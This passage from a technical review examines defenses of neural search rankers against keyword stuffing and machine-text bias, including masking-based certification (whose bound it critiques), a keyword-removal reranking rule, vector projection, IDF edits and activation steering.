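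Average nDCG@5 fell from 0.493 to 0.475, but the change also varied widely between datasets. Scores fell on nine of the 14 datasets, rose on four and did not change on MS MARCO. They fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on the TREC 2019 queries and from 0.418 to 0.350 on the debate questions. The TREC result deserves more weight than the unchanged MS MARCO score, because MS MARCO usually has only one passage marked relevant per query, so its score may not reflect a decline in the rest of the list.

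Balancing polish in this way could make keyword stuffing more effective. A passage that answers another query rarely shares many words with the current query, so the retriever can pick the right answer during training just by matching words. Using BM25 to choose negatives from the same pool avoids much of this problem, because those passages share words with the query. That version reduced the average preference just as much and scored slightly higher on the TREC 2019 queries, at 0.667. Huang and colleagues did not test either version on stuffed pages or against an author who rewrote pages in response.

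### Masking words and taking a vote

RobustMask hides some of a passage's words at random and scores the rest. In the researchers' tests, it repeated this 50 to 200 times, hiding different words each time. It can then compare two passages by majority vote across the masked copies, or rank a whole list by average score. The base model is BERT, which learned language by predicting masked words. The researchers trained it further on masked passages so that it could rank incomplete text.

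Masking is a plausible defense against stuffing because it usually hides part of an inserted query. If a 60-word passage contains a six-word query once, the query stays intact in about 10% of masked copies with 30% masking, 0.3% with 60% masking, and almost none with 90% masking. Individual query words can still be visible. If they make up a third of the passage, an average of two of the six words left visible by 90% masking will be query words. The researchers did not test an author who increased the repetition to get past the mask.

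#### What the certificate covers

Researchers have tested most defenses only against particular attacks. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Liu and colleagues certify a query if no replacement of up to *R* words in a passage ranked outside the top *K* can move that passage into the top *K*.

The proof relies on the fact that a copy can't be affected by words it hides. If a passage has *T* words and each copy shows *k* of them, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

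$$\Delta=1-\binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

For a 60-word passage with three changed words, Δ, the share of masked copies that show at least one change, is 98% with 30% masking, 79% with 60% masking and 28% with 90% masking. The other copies are identical before and after the attack. If *β* is the average score, between 0 and 1, of the copies that show a change, the attack can raise the passage's average score by at most *β*Δ. A passage ranked eleventh therefore can't enter the top ten if the tenth passage's average score is more than *β*Δ higher.

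With 90% masking and the worst case of *β* = 1, certifying three changed words requires a lead of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 18 changed words, 30% of the passage, the required lead is 0.90. The scores of the tenth and eleventh passages are usually much closer than that, so a strict certificate that allows many changed words would cover few queries.

The paper reports much stronger results. According to its abstract, the system certifies over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content, which would be about 17 words in an average 58-word passage. According to its introduction, the system certifies 58% of queries for the top ten, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier certified method. As the masking rate rises, the system certifies fewer queries but tolerates more changed words in those it certifies.

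These figures are doubtful because the published bound multiplies *β*Δ by an extra factor, one over the number of possible masks, which makes it too small. For example, suppose a ranker gives "rice" a score of 1 and everything else 0. If each copy of the two-word passage "blue car" shows only one word, changing "blue" to "rice" raises the average score from 0 to 0.5. The correct bound is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the extra factor of 1/2 reduces the published bound to 0.25, which is less than the actual rise.

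For a 60-word passage with six visible words, the extra factor is about one in 50 million, so almost any lead would qualify for a certificate. The published procedure for computing certificates includes the same factor. Unless the researchers' code differs from the paper, the certified shares are not a guarantee.

Two other problems would remain after a correction. The procedure estimates *β* from the original passage with random positions marked as changed, but an attacker would choose words that raise *β*. The proof also compares passages position by position, so inserting one sentence at the start moves every later word and makes nearly every position count as changed. The certificate would therefore not cover one of the most effective edits in the insertion tests, or the study's own stuffing attack, which put the query at the start and cut the same number of words from the end.

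#### Cost and tested protection

The masking results in the attack table don't depend on the proof. They are encouraging, especially for keyword stuffing, where 90% masking cut the attack's success rate from 92.9% to 11.9%. Lower masking rates reduced ordinary ranking quality only slightly. On MS MARCO, nDCG@10 was 0.404 without masking, 0.402 with 30% masking and 0.403 with 60%. CertDR, which randomly replaces words with synonyms, scored 0.369 and also requires knowledge of which synonyms an attacker might use.

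The paper's table of ordinary ranking quality stops at 60% masking, although 90% gave the best protection. The researchers describe the decline across masking rates on TREC 2019 as minor in most cases. More detail on ranking quality would be especially useful for BGE, a dense retriever they also tested. With 90% masking, none of the four attacks got a passage into BGE's top ten, but a ranker that ignored the text entirely would resist them just as well. The result therefore means little without a measure of how well BGE still ranks at that masking rate.

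Masking also takes more computing time. Reranking a hundred candidates with 50 copies of each takes 5,000 scorings instead of 100. The researchers consider this acceptable for a small model that can process many copies in parallel, but it would require a lot of computation with an LLM reranker.

### Scoring what remains without the query's words

A more direct remedy for keyword stuffing is to ignore the query's words when scoring a page. *From Association to Causation* describes such a rule, which reorders a dense retriever's top results without any training:

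1. Extract the main keywords of the query and of the page, weighting each by TF-IDF.
2. Remove every page keyword that also appears in the query or whose vector has a similarity of at least 0.6 to that of a query keyword.
3. Average the vectors of the remaining keywords, using their weights.
4. Score the page by the similarity between this average and the query's vector.

For a query about how long cooked rice keeps, the rule would remove "rice" and "cooked" from a useful page and might leave "refrigerator", "days" and "airtight". A page that only repeats the query would have few words left to score.

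The researchers derive the rule from a causal diagram in which shared keywords and remaining keywords both produce a page. They present the diagram as motivation, not as an estimate of cause and effect, so the evidence for the rule is its results.

They built eight small collections, each with one right answer and two stuffed pages among its documents. They also tested the rule on three standard benchmarks, where it reordered the top 20 results. The table compares the rule with plain similarity from the BGE-M3 dense retriever, a trained cross-encoder with 568 million parameters, and an equal mix of similarity and the rule.

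| Measure | Similarity | Cross-encoder | Remaining words | Equal mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean rank of right answer (lower is better) | 2.88 | 2.63 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Mean rank of stuffed pages (higher is better) | 2.00 | 2.06 | 4.50 | 3.13 |
| nDCG@10, scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.157 | 0.550 |
| nDCG@10, medical queries (NFCorpus) | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.136 | 0.266 |
| nDCG@10, counterarguments (ArguAna) | 0.398 | 0.470 | 0.213 | 0.316 |

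The cross-encoder improved the right answer's position in only one of the eight collections, while the new rule improved it in all eight. An earlier version of the rule removed only exact matches, and its mean rank was 2.63, no better than the cross-encoder's. The researchers added the similarity threshold after studying those failures and reported the improvement on the same collections, so the evidence is less independent than it appears.

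The benchmark losses show how much useful information the query's words carry. A claim in SciFact restates the finding of the abstract that supports it, so removing the shared words removes most of the evidence that the two match. The researchers also split the benchmark queries by how many keywords each shared with the candidates, and plain similarity beat the rule in both halves.

The cross-encoder ranked best on ordinary text but failed on stuffed pages, while the rule that fixed the stuffed collections made rankings of ordinary text much worse. The equal mix kept most of the gain on stuffed pages, but its nDCG on the benchmarks was 14% to 21% lower than plain similarity's.

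The researchers propose testing the rule on a sample of labeled queries and turning it on only if it helps. In simulations, 30 queries were enough to keep the rule off for the benchmark collections at least 95% of the time, and four were enough to turn it on for the stuffed collections every time. The second result was inevitable because the rule had improved all eight stuffed collections the simulation drew from.

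The decision to use the rule also applies to a whole collection, while spammers target queries that make money. A web search engine could find that the rule hurts results on average and leave it off even for "best headphones", where it might help. The researchers tried to decide for each query separately, using statistics such as keyword overlap, but these could not distinguish stuffed collections from ordinary ones.

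No one in the study tried to evade the rule, but its design suggests a way to do it. An author could stuff the page with related terms whose similarity to every query word is just below 0.6, for example using "leftovers" instead of "rice". The rule would keep those terms, and repeating them would increase their weight.

### Removing a direction from a passage's vector

Internal edits change a trained model's vectors instead of its training data or scoring formula. Huang and colleagues tried one on the preference for machine-written text. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from the vector of its machine rewrite and averaged the differences to get a direction *n* of length 1. They then removed that direction from every passage vector *v*:

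$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle n$$

The score is the dot product of the passage's vector *v* and the query's vector *q*, so the edit changes it by −⟨*q*, *n*⟩⟨*v*, *n*⟩. Two passages that differ only along *n* now get the same score. To test whether the direction carried over to new material, the researchers estimated it each time from 1,100 pairs in other datasets.

The edit weakened the average preference of all five retrievers trained on relevance labels, but DRAGON kept 68% of its original preference while ANCE kept only 13%. As with the training method, the average overstates the improvement because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. On SciFact, ANCE changed from a slight preference for machine text (−0.025) to a larger one for human text (+0.095). The average size of its preference, ignoring direction, fell from 0.106 to 0.041. Across five datasets, the edit left 51% of the original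 preference, compared with 65% for an earlier correction based on perplexity.

A single direction can't capture everything that a rewrite changes. For passages in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the difference between a passage's vector and its rewrite's vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the common direction. For one passage the similarity was −0.22, so the rewrite moved the vector partly against that direction.

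Huang and colleagues found that *n* points partly in the same direction as the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages, so removing it may discard some evidence of relevance along with the style. They give no measure of ranking quality afterward, and they did not test the edit against an author trying to raise a passage's rank. The method also relies on a separate vector for each passage, which a cross-encoder doesn't produce, so a cross-encoder reranker would need a different version.

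### Changing a word's importance

The IDF edit targets word matching more directly. Lu and colleagues found that MiniLM stores something like IDF in its embedding matrix, and that changing the stored value for a word changes how much the word affects the score. An operator could lower the value for a heavily stuffed word, so that the model treats it as common and gives it less weight.

The edit would change how much each match adds to the score, but not how the model counts matches. BM25's formula roughly shows the effect. If a word's IDF falls from 9 to 3, repeating the word ten times instead of using it once in a passage of fixed length adds 2.9 to the score instead of 8.7. But the score for the first, legitimate occurrence also falls from 9 to 3. The query's other words then matter more, and an author can repeat those instead.

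The ranker uses the same embedding matrix for every query, so making "rice" less important to stop one spammer would affect all searches about rice. The edit might suit a word that appears almost only in spam. Lu and colleagues used the edit to understand the ranker and did not test it as a defense against an author trying to outrank other pages.

### Steering LLM rerankers

Steering adds to or subtracts from a model's internal values while it runs. *RankSteer* (Wang, Chen and Verberne, 2026) uses it to improve LLM rerankers that judge one passage at a time by answering "Yes" or "No". The paper argues that these models contain more information about relevance than their answers reflect.

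They define a decision direction as the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No", scaled to length 1. To find what the answer leaves out, they average the differences between the model's hidden vectors for relevant and irrelevant passages, then remove the part that lies along the decision direction. They call the result the evidence direction. At every layer, the method adjusts the hidden vector *h* for the prompt's last token along both:

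$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\langle h,v_{\text{dec}}\rangle v_{\text{dec}}-\beta\langle h,v_{\text{evid}}\rangle v_{\text{evid}}$$

The constants *α* and *β* set the strength. The main version uses a third direction, taken from prompts that give the model different roles, to control how strongly the decision adjustment applies.

The researchers found the directions from five TREC 2019 queries, tuned the strengths on the other 38, and then kept both fixed. On the TREC 2020 queries, nDCG@10 rose from 0.623 to 0.646 for Llama, from 0.508 to 0.636 for Mistral and from 0.616 to 0.659 for Qwen. Results on eight other collections were mixed. Llama's average rose only from 0.454 to 0.459, and its scores fell on scientific claims and news articles. Adjusting along random directions had almost no effect on ranking quality, so the gains depended on the specific directions used.

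RankSteer aims to improve accuracy, and its main experiments include no manipulated pages. It could even help a page stuffed with query words. The researchers found the evidence direction using only relevant passages that the model already ranked high and irrelevant ones it already ranked low. This excluded the model's mistakes, including any irrelevant passage that ranked high because it repeated the query. If the model relies partly on repeated words, the evidence direction probably includes that reliance.

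An operator could choose other examples, such as pairs of honest and stuffed passages, and steer the model away from the difference between them. This would work only if the model represents stuffing separately from ordinary word matching.

### When one set of heads carries two signals

A study of gender bias gives the best available indication of how hard that separation might be. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, August 2026) looked for the parts of five dense retrievers that respond to gendered words. They used 118 queries for which gender should not matter, such as one about nursing careers. Each query has a relevant and an irrelevant document, and each document comes in male, female and neutral versions that are otherwise identical.

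Gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions higher than female ones. The researchers traced these differences with activation patching and path patching. They were already present in the starting vectors of the gendered words. In the three retrievers built on DistilBERT, they then passed through a few attention heads in the last two of six layers, with the strongest effects in heads 5.3 and 5.11. A larger BERT retriever showed a similar pattern, but in a small MiniLM retriever the effect was spread across more heads.

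To check whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with average values. This reduced the score differences, especially between male and female versions, but some of the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those cases, the neutral word often appeared in the query too, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", so replacing it with a gendered word removed a query match as well as changing the gender.

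Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry both gender and term-matching signals. The surviving differences are puzzling evidence for this, because disabling heads that carried the matching signal should have reduced them. These differences suggest that matching also happens elsewhere in the model. Attention patterns support the conclusion better. The same heads attended more to query-matching words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones, but about equally to gendered words in both. Attention alone doesn't prove what a head contributes to the score, so it is likely but not certain that the heads do both.

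The researchers then tried steering at two points, using 100 documents and strengths from −5 to 5. They built the steering vector from the average difference between versions of the same document.

- *At the gendered word's starting vector,* steering in either direction shrank the gap between male and female versions. A real correction would be expected to widen the gap in one direction, so the researchers allow that the edit may only be adding noise.
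- *At the late attention heads,* steering one way favored female versions and steering the other way favored male ones. This gives an operator more control, but it acts where the model also seems to combine evidence of relevance.

If the gender and matching signals point in partly the same direction inside these heads, steering one will shift the other. The researchers raise this risk but did not measure ranking quality after steering, so the size of any side effect is unknown.

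Keyword stuffing is probably harder to isolate than gender. A gendered word can be irrelevant to a query while the rest of the document answers it, so an ideal edit could remove the gender bias without making the rankings worse. But a stuffed query word produces the same kind of match as one used normally, so the model would have to detect from the surrounding text that the match adds nothing, and then ignore it.

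Early attention heads might be a more selective target. Earlier work on TAS-B, one of the five retrievers, found heads in the first four layers that respond to repeated words. Weakening them could reduce the reward for repeating a word without changing the reward for its first match. But these heads had the most influence on passages that already ranked high, where repetition may be useful evidence, so weakening them could also make the ranking worse.

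None of these studies of internal edits reports a test against keyword stuffing or against an author who adapts to the ranker. Such a test would have to measure both ordinary ranking quality and the rank of stuffed pages at each strength of the edit. It would also have to let the author revise the pages after every change to the ranker.
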